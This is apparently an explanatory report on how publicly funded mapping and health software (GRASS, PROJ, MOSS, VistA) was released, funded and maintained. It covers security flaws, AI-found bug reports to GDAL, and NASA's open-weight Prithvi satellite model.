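In 2006, GRASS became a founding project of the Open Source Geospatial Foundation (OSGeo). OSGeo hosts its website and mailing lists and helps pay for meetings, but does not employ a staff of programmers to maintain it. According to GRASS's *Governance*, a nine-member steering committee elected by contributors oversees the project, and at least one member of the core development team must approve each code change.

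As of late November 2026, the latest version was 8.5.0, released on 8 May. According to the GRASS release announcement, it contains more than 2,570 changes, and over 70 people contributed code during two years of work. The changes include fixes for more than 500 security issues reported by Coverity Scan, an automated checker. These reports are likely faults, not proven ways to attack a system, but their number suggests how much repair an old code base can need. The committee had hoped to release version 8.6 about six months after 8.5.0, according to GRASS's *PSC Meeting 2026-05-08* (2026).

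Seventy people contribute to GRASS, but a much smaller group reviews the work and maintains the whole system. In its annual report, GRASS (2025) counts 44 people who changed the main code that year. The five most active made 685 edits in total, between 90 and 205 each. Four of those five were also among the five leading reviewers for version 8.5.0.

Two of those four, Vaclav Petras and Anna Petrasova, work at North Carolina State University, which received a grant of about $1.5 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2023. Mitasova, who had kept GRASS going at Illinois in the 1990s, led the project. The money was shared among four universities and paid for work such as mentoring, new documentation, easier installation and automated checks on code. Petras said in NC State's *NSF-Funded Project Will Expand Access to Open-Source Geospatial Program* that the main aim was not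 to fix a particular bug or add a feature. Petras and Petrasova (2025) wrote in *Curation, Dissemination, and Reusability of Research Code in GRASS* that the programme did not fund new tools, bug fixes or ongoing maintenance.

In practice the distinction was less clear, because grant staff did fix bugs as part of improving the code's quality. Several reviewers without NSF support also played "crucial roles" in checking the changes, according to a GRASS progress report.

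The grant was to last two years, but NSF lists its end date as 31 August 2026, a year later than planned. NSF has replaced the programme that funded it, and the first deadline for NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* fell on 1 September 2026, the day after the grant ended, so even a successful application would have left a gap in funding. The project does not appear to have announced a successor grant.

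The project's remaining funding is modest. Its proposed budget for 2026, on the GRASS wiki, included a request for $2,000 from OSGeo and $550 in expected donations. Money for larger costs has to come from elsewhere. According to the GRASS sponsorship page, the annual meeting of contributors alone costs between $15,000 and $30,000, and people develop and maintain the software "largely without dedicated funding". The project now takes sponsorship through NumFOCUS, a non-profit that handles money for scientific software, and hopes eventually to pay for developers' time.

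Work continued after the grant ended. GRASS (2026) reports that at the July 2026 meeting in Italy, shortly before the money ran out, contributors closed 144 proposed changes in nine days and five people made their first contribution. OSGeo, the American company Bohannan Huston and the association FOSSGIS paid for the meeting, and several employers donated their staff's time. The organisers noted that maintenance is slower when the team is scattered. A few months is too short a time to tell whether the project will slow down without the grant, but its 2025 report said that some planned improvements would require new funding.

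### What the missing copyright contributed

GRASS's legal status barely changed between 1985 and 1999. In that time it spread to about a thousand sites, lost most of its users and moved to a university. The absence of copyright cannot by itself explain both the spread and the loss of users. Funding fits the pattern much better. While the Army was paying, GRASS had programmers, documentation, regular releases and somebody to answer questions. Most users left when the Army withdrew, though some would probably have left anyway as commercial software became cheaper and better.

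The lack of copyright mattered most after the withdrawal, because Baylor could start working from the code without anyone's consent. Had a private vendor abandoned the product, Baylor would have needed the owner's permission and might have had to pay for it. Free copying had also helped companies sell GRASS services and agencies share the software. An open-source licence would have given all of them the permission they needed, however, as the GPL has done since 1999. One drawback of the public domain was that it offered the companies in the 1989 talks nothing they could own. That may have been fortunate, because a company with exclusive rights could have dropped GRASS for something more profitable, as LAS dropped its version, and nobody else could have taken it over.

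The Army funded the original system and helped create much of the community that later saved it. Westervelt helped Baylor collect the unreleased code, and Mitasova worked in a laboratory that CERL had helped to found. People outside the Army kept GRASS alive after 1996, but they were only loosely volunteers. Many were university researchers who needed the software for their own studies, and others worked for companies that used it. Their employers and research grants have paid for part of this work.

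CERL's final release of GRASS, in 1996, came closest to what a release mandate alone would guarantee. The files were public and legally free to use, but CERL provided no tutorials or support. Nearly two years passed before anyone issued another version, and they had help from the original developers. A law requiring publication would not have secured Byers's telephone call to Westervelt or Westervelt's help, which were both voluntary.

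## PROJ and MOSS: a library that lasted and a system that did not

PROJ and MOSS both began in the Interior Department in the late 1970s, and outsiders were free to copy either program. PROJ now converts coordinates in a wide range of mapping programs. Work on MOSS stopped in about 1985, and its users moved to commercial products. Neither program was under copyright, so something else must explain why only PROJ lasted.

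### What a projection computes

A projection converts a latitude and a longitude into two distances on a flat grid, one east and one north. For example, the point at 41.5 degrees north and 70.5 degrees west is in the sea about 15 km east of Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where Gerald Evenden wrote PROJ. The Universal Transverse Mercator grid, a common choice for detailed maps, divides the world into 60 zones, each six degrees of longitude wide. The point falls in zone 19, whose central line runs along 69 degrees west, so it is 1.5 degrees west of that line, or about 125.2 km at that latitude.

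The grid gives the central line an easting of 500,000 m so that no point in the zone has a negative easting. It also multiplies distances by 0.9996, which makes the map slightly too small along the central line but reduces the stretching at the edges of the zone. With the model of the Earth's shape that GPS uses, the point has an easting of 374,804 m and a northing of 4,595,350 m from the equator.

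Both constants are in the source code that Evenden (1983) printed in *Forward and inverse cartographic projection procedures*, a Geological Survey report. The code could also convert metres back to degrees. Evenden did not need this to draw maps, but it gave him a convenient test. If a point converted to metres and back did not return to its starting position, one of the two procedures was wrong.

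### Evenden's library and its split

In the late 1970s the Survey's Woods Hole office wanted software to plot maps. Evenden (2004) recalled in *Brief history of PROJ* that projection programs were scarce. He knew of one from the CIA and another from the Survey's own topographers. The topographers' program did nearly what he needed, but it was hard to build into other software and he thought its code was a nightmare. He wrote his own, using formulas John Snyder had published in a Survey bulletin and procedures from another programmer. He thought the projection code had other uses, so he kept it almost completely separate from MAPGEN, the program that drew the maps.

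The Survey published the results itself, so nobody needed a FOIA request to get them. The 1983 report covered 19 projections and printed the full source code, which was also available on magnetic tape. The program had about 70 projections by its third release, documented in Evenden's manual *Cartographic projection procedures for the UNIX environment* (1990).

Evenden retired in about 1994 and kept improving PROJ, which had always been partly a hobby. The Survey's last release could also convert between datums. A datum ties a model of the Earth's shape to the ground, and the same latitude and longitude can refer to places many metres apart on different datums. Evenden's conversions covered only the United States. Data for other countries had been hard to obtain, and he wrote that people who asked for it risked being taken for a "dangerous spy". He eventually issued a new library, libproj4,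 that handled projections but not datums. Programs written for the older PROJ could not use it without changes.

Frank Warmerdam, another programmer, had meanwhile taken over the older version, and its developers had changed its internals. By 2004 there were two incompatible libraries with almost the same name. Most applications stayed with the older one, as Evenden noted, and today's PROJ descends from it. Users did not need his consent to keep using the older library, so he could not make them switch to libproj4.

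Warmerdam put PROJ under the MIT licence because "public domain" has no clear legal meaning in many countries. According to PROJ's *About*, he considered the licence effectively equivalent to public domain, since it lets anyone use the code as they wish, even in closed products. The GRASS developers had chosen the GPL to keep their code out of closed products. Warmerdam named himself as the copyright holder, although Evenden had done essentially all the work up to then.

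PROJ later changed hands again. By 2017, Warmerdam had a demanding job at Planet, a satellite-imaging company. In *Gerald I Evenden OBIT*, a post to the mailing list's discussion of Evenden's obituary, Warmerdam (2017) wrote that he was pleased others had continued his work. A steering committee now votes on releases.

### Who pays for PROJ

Much of the money for PROJ comes through GDAL, a larger library that reads and writes many map data formats and relies on PROJ for coordinates. For years there was very little money. In 2008 three companies gave GDAL $3,000 each, which left $6,750 after OSGeo took its share, according to GDAL's *Sponsorship Funds*.

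Ten years later, the way both libraries handled coordinate systems needed an overhaul. According to GDAL (2018), no single organisation had offered to fund such a large job. Four developers, including Even Rouault and Howard Butler, organised a "barn raising", named after the custom of neighbours building a barn together. They raised $144,000 from 25 supporters, as GoGeomatics reported in *Open source geospatial coordinate sytem libraries are being revised*. The last third of the money came in on 14 May 2018, the day of the public launch. The money paid for a shared database of coordinate systems and the code to use it, which became part of PROJ 6.0.

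One supporter was ESRI. Commercial vendors had objected to GRASS as a competitor. They have less reason to object to PROJ, because they can build it into their own products and the MIT licence lets them keep those products closed.

However, a single campaign could not pay for routine repairs. When GDAL started a permanent sponsorship programme, Rouault wrote in *Sustainable GDAL initiative and fundraising* (2021) that the project had attracted contributions for new features but lacked money for maintenance. Until then, GDAL had depended entirely on consulting work. Butler wrote in *Building the GDAL Sponsorship Program* (2026) that most of this work came through one person who had made a business of managing the project.

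Companies and agencies now sponsor GDAL annually, paying at least $50,000 for gold, $25,000 for silver or $10,000 for bronze. GDAL's *RFC 80* allows the project to spend this money on software it depends on, including PROJ. In September 2025, *GDAL Maintainers Meeting Minutes* (Butler, 2025) reported renewals from NASA at gold, Safe Software at silver and New Zealand's land information agency at bronze. At the published rates, these three sponsorships are worth at least $85,000 a year. The US government therefore still helps to pay for PROJ, three decades after its author left the Survey. Planet renewed as a gold sponsor for 2026.

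The income is not secure. In July 2025 Butler called the year's fundraising "frustrating" and complained that a large cloud company no longer saw any benefit in contributing. By May 2026 GDAL's maintainers had added a log message that appears when people use the software with certain storage services whose operators do not sponsor the project.

Many people who rely on PROJ noticed it only when something went wrong. Version 9.8.0, released on 2 March 2026, included a routine update of the EPSG registry, a catalogue of coordinate systems that a separate organisation maintains. The update introduced national versions of ETRS89, the common European datum, and some conversions in several countries stopped giving the expected results. PROJ's users had to deal with the problem, although the library's own code had not caused it. In *ETRS89-XXX fallouts (aka PROJ 9.8.0 related issues)*, Rouault (2026)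 suggested that a software bundle including QGIS, a popular open-source GIS, temporarily go back to the previous version of PROJ.

Once the maintainers decided to issue a repair, they had a version ready for testing in less than a week, over the Easter holidays. Six committee members approved it, and it came out on 10 April. One of the six, Jimenez Shaw, noted in *Thoughts after PROJ 9.8.1* (2026) that complaints had come from people he had never seen on the mailing list. "PROJ was important, but nobody was saying it when it was working!" he wrote, and asked users to consider sponsorship. Rouault was still spending time on the problem in July, when the registry issued two new versions in two days.

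### Finding faults by machine

Since 2017 GDAL has been part of OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously feeds programs partly random data and reports any input that makes them fail. In just over four years OSS-Fuzz found 1,787 problems, of which 38 were still open when Rouault (2021) wrote *Analyze of OSS-Fuzz related data on GDAL*. The total includes faults in PROJ and other libraries that GDAL uses, but Rouault gave no separate count for PROJ.

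The reports covered performance problems as well as security holes. Of the 1,213 code changes that Rouault traced to them, 174 dealt with excessive memory use and 102 with slow processing. About 190 corrected code that could read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which can crash a program and sometimes lets an attacker run their own code. Rouault credited the new sponsorship programme with paying for this "unsexy" work.

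In 2026 the maintainers also began to receive reports from AI models. That February Rouault (2026), in *Call for review*, accepted such reports as long as a conventional tool confirmed each fault. He also wanted the most serious faults reported first, rather than hundreds at once. According to Butler (2026), in *GDAL Maintainers Meeting Minutes*, Rouault listed about ten security topics from Anthropic's Claude Mythos at the maintainers' meeting in May. Most concerned the code for NetCDF and GRIB, two formats for weather and climate data.

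Anthropic has published at least eight of its GDAL findings. One, *ANT-2026-QPYFFTMS · osgeo/gdal* (2026), concerns code that reads grids from ESRI's ARC/INFO. Before unpacking a grid, the program checked that it had set aside enough memory, but it compared the memory's size in bytes with the number of entries needed. Each entry takes four bytes, so the check could pass with only a quarter of the memory needed. The fix divides the size in bytes by four.

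Claude Sonnet 4.6 found this fault on 24 March. Anthropic's report included a file that made the program stop but did not identify the faulty line, so somebody still had to diagnose it. The security firm Ada Logics confirmed the fault and reported it on 29 April to the maintainers, who released a fix on 8 May.

Many other projects have been slower. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 faults to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, and others may have been false alarms. Even so, models were finding faults much faster than maintainers were repairing them. GDAL had people with paid time to respond, though this does not prove that money was why it responded faster. None of the public advisories on Anthropic's list concerns PROJ, which handles far fewer file formats.

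A fix from the maintainers also has to reach users. Debian's *CVE 2026 8088* (2026) concerns another GDAL fault, in the code for a satellite data format. It lists three existing releases of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, as still vulnerable after GDAL had corrected the code.

### How the Fish and Wildlife Service got MOSS

As coal mining expanded in the Rocky Mountain states in the mid-1970s, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to assess how strip mines would affect wildlife. In early 1976, with money from the Environmental Protection Agency, it asked for proposals for a GIS, and later that year it hired the Federation of Rocky Mountain States, a non-profit. Carl Reed, whose *MOSS – A Historical Perspective* is the main account of what followed, joined the contractor's team in January 1977 as designer and programmer. He became a federal employee only after finishing the first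 versions, so the rule against copyright in federal employees' work did not by itself put MOSS in the public domain, though the agencies treated it as public property.

The team spent six months interviewing biologists and planners and surveying existing software. Reed found about 70 mapping packages, 54 of them documented well enough to study, but none met even half of the Service's needs. All of them ran in batches, so a user had to submit a job and wait for the result. The Service wanted a system that people could query as they worked, so it decided to build one and told the team to use as much existing public-domain code as possible.

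Reed used David Douglas's test for whether a point lies inside an area and the geographer Waldo Tobler's code for shading areas. He translated another routine from the business language COBOL and extended others that he and fellow graduate students had written at Buffalo. He built a command language close to English on top of this code. A user could type PLOT ROADS to draw a road map, or OVERLAY (2 4) to combine two earlier selections. The Service tried MOSS in a pilot project in 1978. Reed had built it in only about a year, partly because he could copy other people's work without negotiating for it.

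By mid-1980 he had moved MOSS from a mainframe to a cheaper minicomputer and joined it to a map-tracing program that the contractor Autometric had written for the National Wetlands Inventory. The Bureau of Land Management's Oregon office was the first outside user. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the Bureau of Reclamation, the National Park Service, an Army mapping laboratory and several states and universities followed within a few years. Like GRASS after it, MOSS had manuals, tutorials and annual users' conferences. Autometric maintained it under contract, installed it for agencies, trained their staff and adapted it to other kinds of computer.

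This success made the system harder to keep unified. In *Evolution of the MOSS geographic information system for 32-bit computer systems*, Thompson and Oleson (1984) warned that MOSS would remain a single system only if the centres working on it coordinated their changes. They also reported strong interest in keeping it in the public domain so that Interior's agencies could share it.

By then, MOSS's design was a problem too. It stored every area as a complete outline, so it held two copies of the boundary between neighbouring fields. Newer systems recorded the boundary once and noted what lay on either side. The Geological Survey hired Autometric to plan a conversion of MOSS to this method, but nobody carried it out. In 1984 a small group of engineers instead began a new program, DeltaMap, which used the newer method from the start. It kept MOSS's style of commands but almost none of its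 code.

OSGeo's *MOSS* dates the end of the system's development to about 1985. All the agencies that had started with MOSS eventually moved to commercial products. The money had not been wasted, because hundreds of federal staff had learned to use a GIS and the agencies converted much of their map data to other formats.

Some time after 2004, Reed was pleased to find that MOSS was still available as open source. By 2020 copies were so rare that finding one at the University of Latvia counted as a rescue. A research institute in Berlin looked after it temporarily. The source code, programs and documentation have been on GitHub and in Zenodo, a research archive, since 2021, and OSGeo lists MOSS as a "heritage project". Anyone with an emulator for old PCs can run the 1985 version, but it is now of historical interest only.

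### Why one lasted

PROJ was much less work to take on than MOSS. Evenden's 1983 version was a set of formulas in separate procedures, and the formula for a Mercator map does not go out of date. A capable programmer could maintain PROJ alone, even in retirement. MOSS was a complete system with its own commands, graphics and data storage, much of which depended on the computers of the day. It needed a contractor's staff, and its central design needed replacing within seven years. But size cannot be decisive, because GRASS was also a large system and it survived.

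It probably mattered more that other software depended on PROJ. People who used MOSS could switch by converting their maps and learning a new program. PROJ's most important users are other programs, including GDAL and the many commercial products that use PROJ through GDAL. Replacing PROJ would mean changing all of them and checking that every coordinate still came out the same, so the companies behind them have a reason to pay for PROJ's upkeep even when they compete with one another.

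PROJ also had successors who kept working on the same code, first Warmerdam and then others. The people best placed to continue MOSS had good technical reasons to start again. Public-domain status did not oblige them to stay, and it did not bring in anyone to replace them.

The internet helped Warmerdam but came too late for MOSS. When Evenden retired, his last official version was on a Survey server, where a programmer elsewhere could find it, change it and share the result with everyone. When MOSS's development ended, four years before GRASS went online, people usually shared programs by mailing tapes. An outsider who wanted to continue MOSS in 1985 would have struggled even to find others who cared about it.

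PROJ had all of these advantages, so comparing it with MOSS alone cannot show how much each one contributed. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is with MAPGEN, the map-drawing program for which Evenden wrote PROJ. The two programs had the same author, office and legal status, and they developed side by side for years. MAPGEN fell out of use when commercial graphics software arrived. PROJ survived because Evenden had kept it separate and other programs could use it.

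### The programs that left no project

Tracing today's open-source mapping projects back to their origins leads to PROJ and GRASS. This makes public-domain release look like a reliable way to found a lasting project, but the search suffers from survivorship bias because it misses programs that died. MOSS had contractors, its own conferences and users across the federal government, and it still lapsed.

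All three programs on the list are there because people remember them, so adding MOSS does not give a survival rate of two in three. The count should also include MAPGEN, the CIA's projection package and the one from the Survey's topographers. Neither package grew into a shared project like PROJ. Reed's 1977 inventory describes systems that he later called long extinct and forgotten, but it mixes commercial and public-domain software, and he did not record how many of each disappeared.

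The survival rate for federal mapping software is therefore unknown, and it is probably well below what the famous cases suggest. A release mandate would apply to everything within its terms, including work that no outsider wants to maintain, so predicting its results would require knowing what became of ordinary releases. Few people have had a reason to track them.

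## VistA: hospital software released under the Freedom of Information Act

VistA, the health record system of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is a better test of what FOIA can do than GRASS or PROJ, because the agencies behind those two programs published the code themselves. For years, people outside the government could get VistA by filing a FOIA request. VA kept using and maintaining the software in its own hospitals, so recipients could expect new versions, unlike the people who took over GRASS in 1996.

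### A system for the whole hospital

Doctors and nurses use VistA to read a patient's history, order tests and prescribe drugs. It also handles staffing and accounting, and tracks car accidents. VA officials counted 133 separate copies of the system, which served more than 1,500 facilities, in *Veterans Health Information Systems and Technology Architecture (VistA)* (2023), the record of a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing.

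VA started the first modules at 20 medical centres in 1978, according to *Modernizing a National Electronic Health Record*. Clinicians did much of the design, and each hospital could adapt the software to its own way of working. This made VistA popular with doctors but hard to change, because programmers had to test every change against each local version. Roger Baker, who ran VA's information technology from 2009 to 2013, asked the committee whether it would prefer "a system that clinicians love and IT people hate" or the reverse.

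Baker cited a commercial laboratory module that VA had working at its hospital in Huntington, West Virginia, by 2012. As far as he knew, no other VA hospital ever got it. Staff would have had to find, check and re-enter all the local settings at each hospital, including drug names.

### What VA released and what it held back

In about 2009 a requester wrote to a VA service desk in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and received the software on CD or DVD. The instructions come from the VHA Office of Health Information's *Requesting VistA Software*, a web page of the Veterans Health Administration, the part of VA that runs its hospitals. They list five packages that VA withheld completely:

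| Package | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Income Verification Match | Checks on the income that patients report |
| IFCAP | Purchasing and budgets |
| Accounts Receivable | Money owed to VA |
| PAID | Personnel and pay |
| CMOP | Mail-order pharmacies |

VA relied on two FOIA exemptions, one for internal rules and practices and the other for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but did not say which applied to which package. The commercial exemption would fit code that VA had licensed from companies. The exemption for internal rules would be much harder to use today because the Supreme Court has narrowed it. None of the five packages deals with treatment on the ward, so a hospital could care for patients without them, but it would need other software to manage its finances and staff.

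By 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) posted its patches every month on a site hosted by WorldVistA, a non-profit that supports VistA's users outside the department, so nobody had to wait for a disc. According to VA's *FOIA version of VistA*, staff redacted any patch that contained passwords or other security information, fixed network addresses, internal comments or proprietary software.

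VA had no legal duty to send out these monthly updates, but its patches plausibly fell under the 1996 rule on posting records that are in demand. The arrangement also depended on VA's view that software could be an agency record. NASA took the opposite view, so a requester there might have received nothing.

### What a recipient still needed

The discs did not contain everything needed to run VistA. The system is written in MUMPS, a language with a built-in database that was developed at Massachusetts General Hospital. MUMPS code needs a program called an engine to run it and store its data, and VA did not own one it could give away. VA's hospitals use a commercial engine from InterSystems. Outside users can buy that engine or install a free one such as YottaDB, but some of VA's code must be changed to work on the free engines.

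*Justifying using multiple routine directories* (Irwin, 2026) describes how Irwin, a volunteer who runs a public demonstration copy of VistA, manages those changes. His engine looks through several folders in order and runs the first copy of a routine it finds. Irwin keeps VA's original code in one folder and his few altered routines in another, which the engine searches first. New patches arrive in a third folder, and a script then moves them into the folder with VA's originals. This lets him install each month's patches without overwriting his own changes.

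Running VistA in a hospital takes more help than running it at a demonstration site. VA warned requesters that VistA "does not self-install" and that people who knew the software had to configure it for each hospital before anyone used it to treat patients. Such people are scarce. In 2023 Daniel McCune, a VA software executive, told the House committee that about 70 percent of the department's MUMPS programmers were already eligible to retire and that it had few ways to replace them.

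Peter Levin, VA's former chief technology officer, called the language "a little bit of a red herring" at the same hearing, because an experienced programmer can learn a new one. Baker thought the rarer skill was knowing how VistA's many parts fit together. On either view, hospitals that got the free code still had to pay for expertise.

### How outside work returned to VA

Even so, VistA spread widely. According to WorldVistA's *About VistA*, versions have run in the Defense Department's hospitals, the Indian Health Service, Mexico's social security institute and the national cancer institute at Cairo University. Jordan uses it under the name Hakeem. The two federal agencies did not need FOIA, since VA could share code with them directly. FOIA mattered more to companies such as Medsphere and to volunteers. Volunteers, many of them VistA programmers, founded WorldVistA in 2003.

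For a long time, VA shared its code but received little back. In 2011 the department went beyond what FOIA required and tried to encourage outside contributions by setting up a non-profit, the Open Source Electronic Health Record Agent (OSEHRA), through a contractor. VA contributed VistA as the starting code, as the Department of Veterans Affairs announced in *VA Launches Open Source Custodian*. OSEHRA was to run a shared collection of code and certify the quality of what others added.

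Improvements made outside VA could be slow to get back into its own copy of VistA. Outsiders had developed their own version of FileMan, the part of VistA that manages its database. This version, MSC FileMan, had features that VA's lacked. VA was legally free to use public-domain code or code under an open licence, but somebody still had to fit it into VA's system and test it. In September 2012 the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VistA Fileman* (2012) gave notice of a contract for this work with a small company, T3 Technologies. The company was to add the outside features to OSEHRA's code and then help VA install the result.

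Almost three years later, Sam Habiel, a programmer in the VistA community, released *MSC Fileman 22.2* (Habiel, 2015). It included improvements made for the Cairo cancer centre, Medsphere and other clients, as well as fixes for bugs that remained in the version VA was then running. VA's own version 22.2 was still in testing in August 2016, when the department posted it as public-domain code in *VA Code in Flight Submission* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2016). Levin later called the consolidation of FileMan probably the most important result of VA's drive to standardise its many copies of VistA. Outside work could therefore reach VA's hospitals, but it took years and VA had to pay for the integration.

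In May 2018 VA decided to replace VistA with a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. OSEHRA closed on 14 February 2020. The decision probably hurt OSEHRA, because VA had founded it to improve VistA and no longer planned to keep the software. Baker complained that VA had cut off investment in improving VistA for 16 of the previous 24 years while it pursued replacements.

OSEHRA mailed about 1.5 terabytes of files to Logica, another non-profit, and its VistA code went to WorldVistA's GitHub account. Logica added its own copyright notice to some of the other material so that an existing organisation would back the licences. VA's own code didn't need this because nobody's permission to use it depended on OSEHRA. The people who had coordinated the work and the money that had supported it were harder to transfer.

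### VA moves to a commercial system

VA was still releasing VistA in 2026. In January, Nancy Anthracite, who uploads files to the FOIA site, replied to Irwin that the patches for September to December were available and that a new copy of the system files would follow. WorldVistA's *ViViaN* (2026), a tool for browsing the code, uses the July release.

The volunteers' side looks more fragile. Changes in VA's releases had caused problems for ViViaN, which Habiel fixed, partly with sponsors' money and partly unpaid. Some VA employees helped by correcting one of the department's data exports. Habiel has also maintained a web version of the documentation for about a decade. Habiel (2026) recalls in *I updated the Fileman Programmers manual with the VA VDL PDF* that VA once had staff whose work he could copy. Without them, the job took far too long by hand, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding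 tool, to update the FileMan manual.

VA is installing the commercial system much faster than before. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, reports that the system went live at six sites between October 2020 and March 2024, and at 13 more within six months of 2026. VA plans to add 26 sites in 2027. In December 2025, GAO reported a plan to finish all of the roughly 170 sites by 2031. About nine in ten sites were therefore still waiting for the new system in November 2026, and VA has to keep VistA running for them.

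VA estimates that the whole programme to replace VistA will cost $56.5 billion, and it has raised the limit on Oracle's contract to $27 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*). It also wants to extend the contract through 2031 (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*).

Outside users cannot get the new system through FOIA on the same terms, because the software belongs to Oracle, which would have a strong claim to trade-secret protection. They can keep every version of VistA they already have, but they will lose most of the new work on it as VA's hospitals stop using it. VA spent about $890 million on VistA in 2022, more than twice as much as in 2018. Much of that pays for running the department's own copies, so outsiders would not have to replace all of it, but no volunteer group has anything close to such a budget. VA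 may keep using a few modules because the commercial system has no equivalent.

Outside users are preparing for this. At WorldVistA's *43rd VistA Community Meeting* in February 2026, they held sessions on saving VistA's legacy, paying for open-source projects and automatically translating MUMPS into Python, a more common language. The programme also includes talks from VA's developers, from Jordan and from the Indian Health Service, which is moving to a new record system too. Two months later, *VistA & RPMS archive + AI-friendly search index* (Barton, 2026) announced a free archive of some 6.3 million files about VistA and its Indian Health Service version.

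### The flaw that a student found

In early 2013, Doug Mackey, a master's student at Georgia Tech, needed a project for a course on network security. He had spent a decade as a security analyst for Australia's Department of Defence, and he wanted to know how well a large government system would withstand a foreign attack. He chose VistA because he could get all its source code. He built a copy in an isolated laboratory, so he never used real patients' records.

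He found a serious flaw after six or seven weeks. When a doctor uses VistA, the program on the doctor's computer sends requests to a central server. The server should check who is asking and what they are allowed to do, but for thousands of database commands it did not. Anyone who could reach the server could have read, changed or deleted medical records. An attacker would first have needed access to the hospital's internal network, but a fraudulent email to one employee can be enough to get it. The flaw was about ten years old and affected the whole of VA's system, according to *Tech student finds hole in VA health records* (Sposito, 2013).

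Mackey tried to warn VA in April and heard nothing for weeks. He told Network World, in a story that Computerworld republished, that neither the government's computer emergency team nor VA's inspector general had replied. At the end of July he turned to an online forum for VistA developers, where people responded. OSEHRA brought together agencies, companies and individuals to write and test a patch. VA issued its own fix on 30 September and had installed it in all its hospitals by 2 October. It planned to adopt OSEHRA's version next, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source community helps with emergency VistA patch*. The Indian Health Service also received the repair, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Student discovery leads to security patch for VistA*.

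Healthcare Dive gave a different timeline, reporting that VA and OSEHRA had been working on the patch since June, before Mackey's forum post. VA said it had developed and installed a patch "as soon as the issue was identified". This is hard to reconcile with a warning in April unless that warning never reached anyone who understood it.

Because the code was readable, Mackey could find the flaw without VA's permission and people outside VA could write a fix. Someone who discovers a dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model has no such line of code to correct. But for about three months Mackey could get nobody to act on what he had found. OSEHRA, which VA had founded by choice only two years earlier, organised the outside effort. VA could push a patch to all its hospitals within two days because it ran them all. Private and foreign hospitals could use OSEHRA's patch, but each had to learn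 of it and install it without VA's help.

### Whether publication helped attackers

Mackey himself saw the danger in publication. Hostile governments could get the same code he studied, and he thought a state with an interest in VA could have found the flaw too. It would have had about a decade to do so. VA knew of no breach, but a skilled intruder might have gone unnoticed.

Secrecy would have slowed an attacker without removing the flaw. Mackey thought the flaw would probably have stayed undiscovered for years if he had not been able to read the code. But the code had been available for years before anyone reported the problem, so publication alone was a slow way to find it. The case for publication depends on whether well-meaning readers search for flaws as hard as hostile ones do, and one lucky student project is weak evidence that they do.

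In 2022 another researcher, the security engineer Zachary Minneker, presented 30 memory faults in free MUMPS engines and critical flaws in how VistA handles logins and passwords, in *How To Get MUMPS Thirty Years Later*. An attacker on a hospital's network might have been able to pose as a doctor and prescribe drugs. That September Representative Tony Gonzales asked VA how it would keep VistA secure during the move to the commercial system, according to Ripon Advance's *Gonzales requests info from VA on keeping patient health records safe, secure*.

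The balance of risk may shift once that move is complete, because attackers and researchers will still have VistA's code but VA will have much less reason to pay for fixes. A hospital in Jordan will have to find someone else to write them.

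## Model weights released by public bodies

The US Geological Survey, which published the mapping software PROJ in 1983, has since helped to make Prithvi, a family of AI models that NASA and IBM train on satellite images. Prithvi does tasks familiar to GRASS users, such as marking flooded land or telling crops apart, but its abilities lie in its weights, which anyone can download. The first version came out in the summer of 2023. NASA also listed the European Space Agency, the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Clark University as partners in its announcement.

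Public money has also paid for general-purpose language models with open weights. Swiss public institutions produced one called Apertus, and South Korea's government is supporting several through a national contest.

### How Prithvi makes a map

*Prithvi-EO-2.0* (Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version of the Prithvi model, which was trained on images of the whole world, whereas the first used only images of the United States. In training, the model takes in four images of the same place, recorded one to six months apart. Each image is 224 pixels wide and each pixel covers 30 metres, so the image shows a square of ground about 6.7 km across. For every pixel, the model receives six measurements of the blue, green, red and infrared light the ground reflected. Some versions also use the date and location. The images come from a public archive that merges pictures from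 the American Landsat satellites and Europe's Sentinel-2.

The larger of the two main models cuts each image into 256 small squares. The training program hides some of them at random, and the model fills them in from the rest. If a hidden square shows a field in July, the same field in April and the neighbouring fields in July offer clues. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the model's guess and the real pixels. The model went through 4.2 million sets of images 400 times.

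Few people need a program that fills in missing squares. To map floods, a user keeps the part of the model that reads images, attaches a new part called a decoder, and fine-tunes the result on images in which people have marked the water. The fine-tuned model outputs a grid with a 1 for each water pixel and a 0 for each land pixel, the same sort of layer that a GIS produces. A GIS user writes the rule for marking a pixel, whereas Prithvi's rule comes from examples.

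Training the larger model took about ten days on 240 graphics processors (roughly 58,000 processor-hours) at a German research centre in Jülich. Each fine-tuning experiment in the paper needed only one graphics processor. The release therefore saves other people the part of the work that takes the most computing.

### A test with 50 images

Szwarcman and colleagues tested how useful Prithvi is for mapping landslides. They fine-tuned both sizes of the model on 3,799 images from four sites in Asia, with every pixel labelled as landslide or not, and used another 800 images for the final test. They compared Prithvi with two versions of U-Net, a popular network for making maps from images, neither of which had Prithvi's earlier training on satellite data. They then repeated the experiment with only 50 training images.

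With 50 training images, the larger Prithvi found 44 percent of the landslide pixels, and 57 percent of the pixels it marked were correct. The better U-Net found only 28 percent, and about 53 percent of its marks were correct. With all 3,799 images, the best Prithvi found 65 percent and the best comparable U-Net 64 percent, so Prithvi's weights add very little for a team with thousands of examples. The weights help a team with few examples much more, which matters because labelling landslides by hand is slow, but a map that misses more than half of the landslide area still needs work.

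Prithvi was among the best models in its own field when it came out. In its developers' own tests on GEO-Bench, a collection of 12 mapping and image-classification tasks, the larger Prithvi had the best average score, ahead of six models from other groups and 8 percent above the first Prithvi. Each model had ten attempts to find good settings for each task, then ran ten times with different random seeds.

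According to a later review, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), TerraMind was the first Earth-observation model of this general kind to beat U-Nets consistently. A team that overlapped with Prithvi's published it two months after the second Prithvi. Even TerraMind led by only about one percentage point on tasks with a single type of image, and by about four where it could combine several types.

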